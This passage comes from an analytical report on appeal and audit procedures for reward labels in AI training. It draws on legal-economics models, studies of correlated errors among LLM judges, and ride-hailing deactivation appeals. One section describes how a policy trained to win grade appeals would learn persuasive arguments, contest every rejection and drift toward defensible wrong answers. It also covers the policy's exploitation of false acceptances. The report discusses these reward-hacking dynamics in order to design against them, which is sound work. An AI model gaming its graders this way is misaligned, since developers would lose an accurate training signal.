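One such payment is a deposit that the appellant gets back after winning. Schwartz argued that authorities can't charge undeserving appellants more because they can't tell them apart. A deposit charges them more on average without anyone having to tell them apart, because they lose it more often. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.1, a deposit of D costs a wronged appellant 0.2D on average and an undeserving one 0.9D. It deters undeserving appellants but not wronged ones if it is more than a ninth of R and less than four times R. For the 60-cent task, any deposit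 between 7 cents and $2.40 would work, a much wider range than for a fee. But one in five wronged appellants loses the deposit as well as the case, a risk that poorly paid workers may be unwilling to take.

A cheap preliminary look can also save money. In an example of Shavell's, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary look reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. It is worthwhile when the appellant's initial chance is between about 23% and 69%. A case with a lower chance should be dropped, and one with a higher chance should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell would let appellants choose whether to start with the preliminary look or the full appeal, because they know most about their own chances. For reward labels, the preliminary look could be a program that tests whether two expressions are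 equal, with a specialist reading only the cases it can't settle.

### Mistakes in the appellant's favour

Someone who benefits from a mistake won't appeal it, whatever an appeal costs. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) compares disputes between two opposed parties with cases such as welfare claims, where only the claimant can appeal. Suppose the right award is $100 and an appeal costs either side $10. With two opposed parties, one of them will appeal any award below $90 or above $110. If only the recipient can appeal, they will still appeal an award below $90, but an award of $500 will stand.

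If only one side can appeal, the first decision may also tilt toward that side. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, uses a mathematical model to show that even an unbiased judge will favour the side with more resources to appeal if the judge strongly dislikes being reversed. If only the policy could contest grades, a rater who disliked being overruled would have a similar reason to pass doubtful answers, which would add to the false acceptances that nobody reports.

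In Cameron and Kornhauser's model, when one party knows the truth and the other may not, a court that can't tell who is right should decide against the informed party, because that party will appeal if the decision is wrong. A grader could likewise fail answers it can't assess, such as those a program can't read, and let whoever vouches for them appeal. This replaces possible false acceptances with possible false rejections, which are easier to appeal. But unless someone knows whether the answer is good and can contest the grade before it is used in training, this only makes the grader stricter.

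### Who could appeal a reward label

No candidate matches the wronged litigant in Shavell's argument, who knows the truth and gains by revealing it. Each candidate has different knowledge and a different stake, and so misses different errors:

| Possible appellant | What it may know | What it stands to gain | Errors it will not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | How it reached the answer and whether repeated attempts agree | A higher reward | False acceptances |
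| The human grader | What they saw and why they chose as they did | Pay and a good record | Mistakes they can't see, or would be penalised for admitting |
| The end user | Whether the answer worked in practice | A better or more pleasing answer | Faults they enjoy or can't detect |
| A separate checking model | Whatever its training and reference material cover | Nothing, unless developers reward it | Mistakes it shares with the grader |
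| An opponent paid to overturn approvals | Ways to show that an answer fails | A payment or reward for each reversal | False rejections |

The policy is the easiest appellant to set up, because it already has the answer and can write an objection in seconds. Each appeal could carry a deduction from its reward. Returning the deduction after a successful appeal would be better than always keeping it, because a good answer would then earn the same reward whether it passed at first or on appeal. But the policy may be unable to identify its correct answers, and it has no incentive to contest a false acceptance, which raises its reward.

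Training a policy to win appeals would also undermine the screen. Suppose an appeal costs 0.3R and f starts at 0.1. Undeserved appeals then lose reward on average, but a few succeed, and training reinforces whatever arguments persuaded the reviewer. f rises as the policy gets better at arguing, and once it passes 0.3, even undeserved appeals gain reward on average, so the policy learns to contest every rejection. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, people accepted wrong answers to reading questions 24 percentage points more often after training. Those people were judging answers, not appeals, but the same increase here would take f from 0.1 to 0.34.

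The developer can raise the cost as f rises, but once f equals p, no fee or deposit can separate the two groups. A safer method is to leave the text of the appeal out of training, so that winning doesn't reinforce the argument. Even then, if the reviewer wrongly reverses a rejection, training still reinforces the bad answer, so the policy may drift towards wrong answers that are easy to defend.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo et al., 2026) shows that a developer can train a model to argue without rewarding it for winning. InternAdvocate writes replies to critical reviews of scientific papers. Su and colleagues collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and authors' replies, and rewarded the model for resembling expert replies, following the required structure and citing papers that its search log shows it found. The log check limits invented citations. But the model's role is to defend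 the paper whether or not the criticism is fair, and the replies it imitates come from authors who wanted their papers accepted. Its objections therefore contain evidence for a reviewer to check, but the fact that it objects is not a sign that the criticism is wrong.

Human graders know when they clicked the wrong button, ran out of time or found the instructions unclear. They gain from contesting a reviewer's criticism of their work, but reporting an error that nobody has noticed could damage their record. Weber-Genzel's annotators withdrew 15% of their labels when they reread them without names attached, so people can recognise many of their own mistakes when it is safe to admit them. A grading team could let raters withdraw a label for a day or two without penalty. Charging raters to withdraw a label would be counterproductive, because they gain almost nothing from the correction. Raters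 still won't report a preference for long answers if they think long answers are better.

**End users** are the only candidates who find out whether an answer worked. They can report some false acceptances that the policy would not, such as approved code that crashes when they run it. They rarely report answers that flatter them or mistakes they don't notice. They also see only the finished model's answers, not the ones it produced in training, so someone at the developer has to trace a complaint back to the grader's mistake. Because users gain little from a correction, reporting should take seconds, and a quick first review should sort the reports.

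**A separate checking model** isn't rewarded based on the grade, so it can dispute false acceptances as well as false rejections. Penalizing its appeals won't reduce them, so the developer has to limit them directly, for example by reviewing only the hundred in which the model is most confident.

Checking the questions that most models miss is already a practical way to find wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of language models on statistics exams, flagged multiple-choice questions that at most one model answered correctly. When the researchers compared these with the original exams, they found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on images or on other questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) applied a stricter filter to 3,076 medical questions.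 They flagged those that all twelve of their main models missed and for which at least eight gave the same wrong answer, then looked for patterns among them. A faulty key is more likely when models agree on one answer than when their mistakes are scattered, but the models may also share a misconception.

Flagging questions that models get wrong won't catch an error in the key if the key contains the same wrong answer that models usually give, because the models will appear to have answered correctly. A checker without a key can be equally unreliable. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with answers calculated from 45,441 records of experimental solar cells. When the judges weren't shown the calculated answers, a leading model accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from database queries, and two smaller models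 accepted 53.9% and 72.3%. Giving the leading judge relevant passages from the literature barely improved its overall agreement with the calculated answers. A checking model therefore needs better evidence than the original grader had, such as a calculation or a verified key.

**Rewarding an opponent for overturning approvals** gives someone a reason to contest false acceptances. The opponent could be a person or a model that searches for an input on which an approved program fails. In Cameron and Kornhauser's account, opposing litigants also deter each other from improper appeals, because the rightful winner would contest an undeserved reversal. A policy defending its answers and an opponent attacking them could deter each other in a similar way, as long as the reviewer can tell who is right.

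The opponent should also have to risk something when it appeals, since it gains from every reversal, deserved or not. The judging model in the example accepted 580 answers, 40 of them wrongly. If the opponent contested all 580 without risking anything, and p and f were again 0.8 and 0.1, the reviewer would correct 32 mistakes and wrongly reject 54 good answers. A deposit would discourage the weaker challenges. It would help more to require proof that the reviewer can check, such as an input that makes the program fail, because this keeps f low even if training makes the opponent more persuasive.

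The opponent is also well placed to look for exploitable errors, because one approved answer with a suspicious feature can lead it to others. A developer could reward the opponent more for finding a fault that affects many answers than for finding a single bad grade, and could plant known bad answers among the approvals to measure how many it finds. The remaining faults will be ones that neither the opponent nor the reviewer can demonstrate, and finding them requires a random audit by someone with better evidence.

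## Choosing who carries out the second review and how

After someone appeals a grade or an audit flags it, a reviewer has to judge the answer again. The reviewer could be another grader of the same kind, a group of graders who vote or discuss the answer, an expert, or anyone with evidence the first grader lacked. The reviewer's accuracy on the answers the first grader misjudged matters most, and a reviewer with a good overall record can still do badly on those.

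### Why the second grader should be independent

Suppose two graders each misjudge a share e of answers, and their mistakes have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one grader's mistakes give no information about the other's. If r is 1, they always go wrong on the same answers. The chance that both are wrong about an answer is

e² + r × e(1 − e)

If each grader is wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of answers when r is 0 and on 12% when r is 0.5. The chance that the second grader repeats the first's mistake is this share divided by e, so it rises from 20% to 60%.

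Even an independent reviewer doesn't help if their verdict simply replaces the first one. Out of 1,000 grades, 200 are wrong. An independent second grader of equal skill would correct 160 of these but would also misjudge 160 of the 800 answers that the first grader got right, so 200 grades would still be wrong. The second grading is useful because it produces a list of 320 disagreements, half of them mistakes by the first grader, that someone else can settle:

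| Second review of all 1,000 grades | Wrong grades left, r = 0 | Wrong grades left, r = 0.5 | Extra work when r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | None |
| A second grader replaces the first | 200 | 200 | 1,000 gradings |
| A third grader breaks ties | 104 | 152 | 1,320 gradings |
| Two graders discuss disagreements | 120 | 160 | 1,000 gradings, 320 discussions |
| An expert settles disagreements | 56 | 128 | 1,000 gradings, 320 expert gradings |
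| An expert regrades everything | 50 | 50 | 1,000 expert gradings |

These figures assume that the expert is wrong 5% of the time and that three-quarters of discussions end in the right verdict. For r = 0.5, they assume that the ordinary graders all give the same verdict on a random half of the answers and judge the rest independently.

When the graders' errors are independent, having an expert settle only their disagreements is almost as good as having the expert regrade everything, and takes about a third of the time. When the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, 120 shared mistakes never reach the expert because the graders agreed on them. Adding graders doesn't solve this. A majority of nine would be wrong on only 2% of answers if their errors were independent, but on 11% at r = 0.5, and no number of extra graders would bring that below 10%.

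Hiding the first grade from the second grader helps to keep r low, but it can't remove a bias they share.

### Judging models share many of their mistakes

Developers often use several judging models instead of several people, expecting models from different companies to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how the second sentence relates to the first in 1,000 pairs, the same task Weber-Genzel's annotators did. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

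The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. The limit for any number of judges with that correlation is 1/r, or about 2.6.

The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The models all agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation between their mistakes to 0.46.

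Some of these shared mistakes may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, on a set of paired chatbot answers with fixed correct choices. People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten of the human annotators would have been equivalent to about six effective votes on the sentence pairs.

Newer and more accurate judges still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With an 8% error rate and that correlation, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first judge's mistakes.

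A second reviewer has to be accurate as well as independent. The correlation between a leading model's mistakes and those of a small open model was only 0.07, and adding five small models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time. A group of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On 300 comparisons about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose how to combine the votes.

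To save money, a developer might have a cheap judge grade everything and pass only its uncertain cases to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried this with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted grade but write no text. On the mistakes that one of them, Jev, had made most confidently, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

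Passing uncertain cases to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which cases to pass on. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Most of the tasks used rating scales, and most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did, so part of the overlap may come from a shared tendency to rate strictly. A second model with the same tendency still wouldn't correct those strict ratings.

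Before choosing a reviewer, a developer can have each candidate regrade answers whose original grades an audit has confirmed or corrected. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this shows how many of the grader's mistakes the candidate would catch and how many correct grades it would overturn.

### When graders discuss their disagreements

Two graders can correct a slip or a misreading by discussing the label if one of them notices the error and can explain it to the other. Discussion takes both graders' time and can't correct a mistake they both made.

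In MicroTalk, a crowdwork system from 2016, workers hold the discussion in writing. They answer alone, justify their answers, and read an argument for the opposite answer before deciding whether to change their own. Doctors who grade medical images sometimes use a similar process called adjudication. They first read each image separately, then discuss the ones they disagree about.

The benefit depends on how often the grader who is right persuades the other. In the example with 320 disagreements, if this happens only half the time, 200 of the 1,000 grades will still be wrong, the same as with one grader. If it happens three-quarters of the time, 120 will be wrong. A developer can measure how often it happens by including answers whose correct grades are already known. A rise in agreement isn't enough evidence, because graders also agree when one pressures the other, as in the consensus meetings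 described earlier. An anonymous written exchange, like the one between Weber-Genzel's annotators, lowers the risk of such pressure.

### What experts and new evidence add

An expert can correct mistakes that ordinary graders share because they lack some knowledge, such as how two drugs interact. Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to send them mainly the answers the graders disagreed on, plus a random sample of those they agreed on.

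New evidence can help even a reviewer who is no more skilled than the first grader. If a program crashes on a valid input, the reviewer doesn't need to be a better programmer to see that it is faulty. But if the person or model that wrote the answer also produces the evidence, the evidence may repeat the answer's mistake.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied AI agents that wrote and tested their own programs for simulating how structures bend and vibrate. The researchers analysed 249 runs in which the agent submitted a faulty program. The agent's tests shared an error with the program in 28.5% of these runs, but more often they covered too little (73.1%) or relied on general consistency checks (70.3%).

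In a further experiment, one agent wrote the program and another tested it. Their estimated chance of succeeding three times out of three was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any agent that tested its own work. The trial was exploratory, and some of the gain may have come from the extra work rather than from independence. The model that wrote the best programs was not the best tester. Only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the known faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for the best tester. A developer should therefore choose a reviewer for its skill at reviewing, even if another model is better at the task.

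The evidence also has to settle the point in dispute. In the study of solar-cell answers described earlier, giving a judge relevant passages barely helped. A failed test usually proves that a program is wrong, but passing shows only that it works on that input. Similarly, source checks can expose an invented quotation but can't show that an essay used a real one well. Running a calculation or test takes little effort once it exists, so most of the work is in writing it and checking that it is right.

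### How the decision rule shifts the errors

With several reviewers, the developer also has to decide how many must accept an answer. Suppose each of three independent graders accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones:

| Rule | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader decides | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Accept if any of the three accepts | 48.8% | 0.1% | 0.51 |
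| Accept if at least two accept | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.87 |
| Accept only if all three accept | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.72 |

Accepting an answer if any of three graders accepts it almost eliminates false rejections, but gives a bad answer three chances to pass. Requiring all three to accept it has the opposite effect. If the graders make the same mistakes, these rules perform more like a single grader.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning in mathematical answers by running one judging model three times on each answer, and reported the results under all three combined rules. They note that if the runs are independent, the strictest rule cubes the single-run false acceptance rate, and the most lenient rule cubes the single-run false rejection rate. Three runs of one model are likely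 to share its misunderstandings, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

An appeal procedure that reviews only rejections is a version of the "any accepts" rule, because an answer needs only one grader to accept it. If every rejection in the example went to a second grader with the same error rates, false rejections would fall from 10% to 1%, but false acceptances would rise from 20% to 36%. J would fall from 0.70 to 0.63, so the appeals would make the training signal worse. Reviewing only the acceptances, and keeping those that the second grader also accepted, would raise J from 0.70 to 0.77.

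When two graders have the same error rates and J is above zero, requiring both to accept gives a higher J if they wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. If they wrongly reject more often, accepting when either accepts is better. A lenient judging model therefore needs a second check on its acceptances, and a strict text-matching program needs one on its rejections. Checking rejections can add little training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer, which adds 6% to the time for each training step. Another system that combines rules with a model takes 25.7% more training time. J treats both kinds of error alike, so a developer who suspects that the policy could exploit false acceptances should lean towards requiring both graders to accept.

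The choice of rule can also change which model looks best. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) graded twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Strict text matching accepted 75% to 90% of answers, depending on the model. When Pall also accepted answers that a judging model approved, the range rose to 94% to 98%, and the model that had come last tied for first. Some of the newly accepted answers had been wrongly rejected, such as a correct amount written without "Rs.", but the higher scores don't show how many of the others the judge accepted by mistake.

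### Whether graders take more care or less

People may grade differently if they know someone could overturn their decisions. In his 2006 paper on adjudicators, Shavell argues that the threat of an appeal improves decisions even if nobody appeals. In his model, a judge knows the right decision but would prefer a different one. The losing side appeals if the decision is far enough from the right one to justify the cost of appealing, so the judge stays just close enough to prevent an appeal.

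Shavell compares this with random monitoring, which deters a judge only if some checks actually take place. Suppose a rater saves 10 cents' worth of effort by giving a grade they know to be careless, and loses 60 cents if an audit catches them. If the audit covers a share m of grades, carelessness doesn't pay when

(1 − m) × 10 < m × 60

The developer therefore has to audit more than one in seven grades. An appeal system could have the same effect with fewer reviews because the people affected already know which grades are wrong.

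That result assumes that both sides can appeal and know the right decision, that the judge can predict when they will appeal, and that the appeal court always gets it right. If judges can't predict appeals, some will happen, and the system may not be worth running. The threat of appeal also can't help raters who don't know the right grade, or discourage false acceptances that nobody will contest, though random audits can discourage the latter.

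Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, argue that judges may instead relax because someone else will correct their mistakes. In their model, a judge cares both about the harm a mistake does and about the embarrassment of being reversed. Suppose a grader would give up 10 cents to avoid a mistake that stands and 4 cents to avoid a reversal, and appeals correct 80% of mistakes. Without appeals, a mistake costs the grader 10 cents. With them, it costs

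0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 cents

so the grader has about half as much reason to be careful. If a reversal cost the grader 15 cents instead, the total would be 14 cents and the grader would take more care. In this model, appeals can therefore weaken the effort of graders who care most about getting the label right and strengthen the effort of those who care most about their record.

If the first graders put in less effort, they would have to make five times as many mistakes to cancel the benefit of a second review that corrects 80% of them. But if half of their mistakes are false acceptances that nobody appeals, the second review corrects only 40% of all mistakes, and an increase in the first graders' error rate from 10% to about 17% would cancel the benefit.

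Chopard and colleagues assume that people appeal only real mistakes and that the chance of correction doesn't depend on the first judge's effort. Their full model also includes how verdicts affect crime. This effect makes the overall result ambiguous and has no clear counterpart in grading.

Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, show that the assumption about effort is crucial. In their model, every judge works harder when appeals are possible if the first judge's work improves the accuracy of the appeal at least as much as that of the original decision. This condition is more likely to hold where the appeal court relies on facts that the first court gathered than where it starts again. Their draft proposes a laboratory experiment to test the theory but has no results.

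This is a reason for a grading team to have the first grader record evidence for the reviewer, such as the line of a program that fails. Seeing that evidence at the start would make the reviewer's judgement less independent, so the reviewer can grade the answer blind, save that verdict, and then read the evidence before making a final decision. To find out whether appeals make its own graders more or less careful, the team could introduce appeals for a randomly chosen half of the graders and compare how both halves grade answers whose correct grades are already known.

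## Reading the overturn rate: lessons from deactivated drivers

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses. It is often the only published figure on a grader's mistakes. Ride-hailing shows why it shouldn't be read as an error rate, though people tend to read it that way. Apps such as Uber and Lyft remove drivers for reasons that include passengers' ratings and complaints. Many drivers appeal, and the reported success rates range from 5% to 90%.

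### How ratings and complaints remove a driver

The companies call a removal a deactivation, and it can be temporary or permanent. After an Uber trip, the passenger can give the driver one to five stars, and Uber averages the driver's last 500 ratings. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, describe the steps Uber followed in Chicago in 2017. A driver reached each step after 25 more rated trips if the averages of the last 50 and the last 500 ratings were both below a threshold:

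| Step | Threshold |
|---|---|
| First warning | 4.6 |
| Second warning | 4.5 |
| Temporary removal, until the driver passes a course | 4.4 |
| Third warning | 4.4 |
| Permanent removal | 4.4 |

Passengers rated only 29.8% of trips, so a new driver with poor ratings from the start would have completed about 420 trips before permanent removal. The thresholds are high because most ratings are five stars. A driver who received only fours and fives would fall below 4.4 if more than 60% were fours. Yet *Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) points out that passengers may think four stars is a good mark.

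Uber has since stopped counting low ratings that passengers give because of price, traffic or a bad map, and one- and two-star ratings from abusive passengers, according to its *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023).

A complaint can get a driver removed much faster. Uber may close an account after one serious safety report or a pattern of milder ones. It also suspends drivers over expired documents and suspected fraud. The company says its staff review every passenger complaint, and Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) adds that drivers can now see some reports in the app and respond before Uber makes a decision.

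Low ratings alone may account for few removals. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber counted 126 drivers removed for this reason in Europe in 2021.

### Whether ratings measure driving or prejudice

US law forbids companies from firing employees because of their race. Rosenblat and colleagues argue that customer ratings may offer a way around this rule. If passengers rate drivers of some races lower, and the company removes drivers with low averages, those drivers lose their work much as if the company had discriminated, even if nobody at the company intends it or knows about it. Noah Zatz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes that other laws besides employment law regulate work, so drivers may have other protections.

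*Discriminating Tastes* relies on evidence from other settings to argue that ratings may be biased. For example, Airbnb hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with African American names, and sellers on Craigslist received fewer and lower offers for an iPod when the photo showed it in a Black person's hand. Rosenblat and colleagues think drivers' ratings are probably biased too, but say that researchers outside Uber can't establish this without the company's data.

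The civil rights group Asian Law Caucus and a drivers' organisation analysed a survey of 810 Californian drivers in *Unchecked Discrimination and Secret Algorithms Fuel Deactivation Crisis Among CA Rideshare Drivers* (2023). Among drivers of colour, 69% had lost access to an app at least temporarily, compared with 57% of white drivers. Nearly half of the drivers who reported discrimination said the customer had given them a low rating. But Uber doesn't show drivers which passenger gave which rating, so some of them may have been guessing.

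The Chicago researchers could compare ratings with driving because Uber's app records speed and braking and detects whether the driver is handling the phone. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) summarises the final version of their study, which covers about 6.9 million rides. Passengers gave higher ratings when the driver kept a steady, moderate speed, rarely braked or accelerated suddenly, and left the phone alone. Drivers whom Uber removed for low ratings had driven significantly worse than average. Drivers who received warnings improved and kept driving better even after Uber told them they were no longer at risk. One of the three researchers was working at Uber when they completed the 2019 version.

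Ratings can track safe driving and still reflect prejudice. The 2019 version compared trips by the same driver to find out what passengers reward, so anything that stays the same from trip to trip, such as the driver's race or accent, could not affect the comparison. The finding about removed drivers is better evidence that the ratings work, but it is an average, and some of those drivers may have driven well.

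Athey and colleagues also found in 2019 that differences between drivers explained less than 5% of the variation in ratings and differences between passengers about 30%, while most of the rest was unexplained. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a driver, but an average is much stronger. If every rating comes from a different passenger, these figures imply that lasting differences between drivers account for about 54% of the variation in averages of 25 ratings and 96% in averages of 500.

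A prejudice that many passengers share remains after averaging, because it lowers the driver's ratings week after week and so looks like a lasting difference in quality. If one passenger in ten gives a driver three stars instead of five because of the driver's accent, the average falls by 0.2. That could take a driver from 4.55 to 4.35, below the threshold for removal in Chicago. A reward model learns its raters' shared habits for the same reason.

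### What happened when Seattle drivers got help

In July 2021, Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers the right to challenge a deactivation through arbitration, and the Drivers Union ran a centre that represented them. For *Deactivation with and without Representation* (2023), Schwartz, Weber and Brown analysed the centre's cases up to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16. The union helped them reach drivers but did not pay for the study.

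*UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) describes a review of 1,420 cases. About 80% of the drivers whom the union helped got their accounts back. The median suspension for reinstated drivers was 111 days, a long time given that 87% of surveyed drivers relied on the income for basic needs.

More than half of the cases were about minor matters, such as an expired licence, a scanned document where the company wanted the original, or a false finding in an automated background check. About 44% were about safety, including complaints from passengers. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, lost his account after two drunk passengers attacked him and then called the police. The police found him not at fault, but Uber took about eleven months to reinstate him.

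The 80% reinstatement rate includes both correct and mistaken deactivations, so it doesn't show that deactivations are largely arbitrary, though *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that they are. A driver who renews an expired licence should get the account back, even if the company was right to suspend it. Uber says safety regulations force it to restrict drivers when there are problems with their documents. A deactivation based on a false finding in a background check is a real mistake.

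Lyft objected that the study looked only at the centre's cases and ignored the other ways drivers could request a review. This is a fair criticism of using the study to estimate the overall error rate. The centre's records leave out drivers who solved the problem by calling the company and drivers who gave up. Because these cases are missing, 80% could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of removed drivers who deserved reinstatement.

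The same gap complicates the study's finding on race. The companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour were more likely to get their accounts back. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the companies more often deactivated drivers of colour for problems that could be resolved. That may be right, but they also found that the companies' own support channels were particularly hard to use for immigrants who don't speak or read English as a first language. If white drivers settled more of their easy cases through those channels, the white drivers who reached the centre would have had harder cases and won less often. Someone would have to review a random sample of deactivations in each group, including those that nobody appealed, to separate the two explanations.

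### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a company removes 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly. Appeals come in from 80 of those 100 drivers and from 45 of the other 900. A perfect reviewer reinstates only the 80, so the overturn rate is 80 out of 125, or 64%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

The overturn rate depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions were wrong. If e is the share of removals that were wrong, w the share of wronged drivers who appeal, and u the share of the others who appeal, then with a perfect reviewer

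overturn rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × u)

Changing who appeals can move the overturn rate in the opposite direction from the error rate:

| Wrong removals per 1,000 | Wronged drivers who appeal | Other drivers who appeal | Appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| 300 | 60 | 180 | 25% |

In the second row, the overturn rate matches the share of wrong removals because 80% of each group appeals. In the third row, the company makes three times as many mistakes as in the first, but its overturn rate is much lower because only 20% of the wrongly removed drivers appeal.

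A high overturn rate can even be a sign that the appeal procedure works, since a well-chosen requirement for appealing discourages people who were treated correctly. The form in the Reddit experiment tripled the success rate of the appeals that moderators reviewed. Because the groups were chosen at random, there is no reason to think moderators had wrongly banned more people in one than in the other.

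The reviewer's mistakes also affect the overturn rate. If the reviewer reverses 80% of wrong removals and 10% of correct ones, the rate in the first row falls from 64% to 55%.

Appeal records alone put very loose limits on the number of mistakes. In the first row, the company knows that it removed 1,000 drivers and that a perfect reviewer reinstated 80 of the 125 who appealed. So at least 80 removals were wrong. But nobody has reviewed the other 875, and the true number could be anything from 80 to 955.

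### Two success rates in New York

In October 2025, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, analysed nearly 350 surveys of deactivated drivers collected by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that 154 of the Uber drivers had appealed, either directly to Uber or through the Independent Drivers Guild, and that 95% of them were still locked out.

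The guild, which Uber partly funds, questioned whether the survey was valid. It said it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated the year before, or 90% of the cases it opened, many within a week.

Both figures could be accurate. The alliance surveyed deactivated drivers, so it would tend to miss those who quickly got their accounts back. The guild counted the cases it opened, so it left out drivers who never contacted it. The guild's appeals panel also doesn't hear cases in which a driver is accused of a crime such as theft or assault. If 4,000 drivers were 90% of the guild's cases, about 440 others lost their cases that year. The survey found only about 146 failed appeals, so the guild's unsuccessful cases could account for all of them.

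Both organisations also had an interest in the result. The alliance was campaigning for a city bill that would ban deactivations without just cause, while the guild opposed the bill because it might undermine the procedure the guild had developed with Uber. Uber said it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud and safety incidents, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the deactivations were mistakes.

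Figures from elsewhere are just as hard to compare. A Somali community organisation in Minnesota submitted 51 cases to Uber in 2023, and Uber reinstated about 12% of the drivers. Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Being cleared is closer to a finding of error than being reinstated is, but the Texas figure is self-reported.

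### Reversals without a review

Some appeals succeed without anyone judging whether the original decision was right. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can contest a social media platform's moderation decisions with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally.

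Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, issues a "default decision" in the user's favour if a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, the centre had received enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 such cases, according to Courthouse News.

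The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts more than 7,000 default decisions and 3,000 in which the centre could review the content. Even if the centre had sided with the platform in all 3,000, users would have won 70% of the total. Default decisions stop platforms from winning by withholding evidence, but they don't show whether the platform's decision was wrong.

The centre also hears complaints about posts that platforms left up. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to keep content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The overturned decisions were false acceptances by the centre's standard, and they reached a reviewer because someone other than the post's author could complain. The 70% doesn't show how often platforms wrongly keep hate speech, because people chose which decisions to contest.

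### What the law now requires

Washington State extended Seattle's protections for ride-hailing drivers statewide. According to Washington State L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, a page from the state's labour department, a company must notify a deactivated driver, give a written reason and name the policy the driver violated. Drivers can appeal with independent representation from the Driver Resource Center if they lose access for three days or more, but not over allegations such as assault or deliberate fraud. Any overturn rate from this system will therefore leave out some of the most serious cases.

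If the two sides can't settle an appeal informally, it goes to a panel that includes a neutral third party. The panel decides whether the company had just cause and can award back pay. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe a back pay formula that uses the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks, plus 12% interest. Seattle's earlier rules set a rate of $200 a day for cases without accepted earnings records. At that rate, a wrongful suspension of 111 days would cost the company $22,200 before interest.

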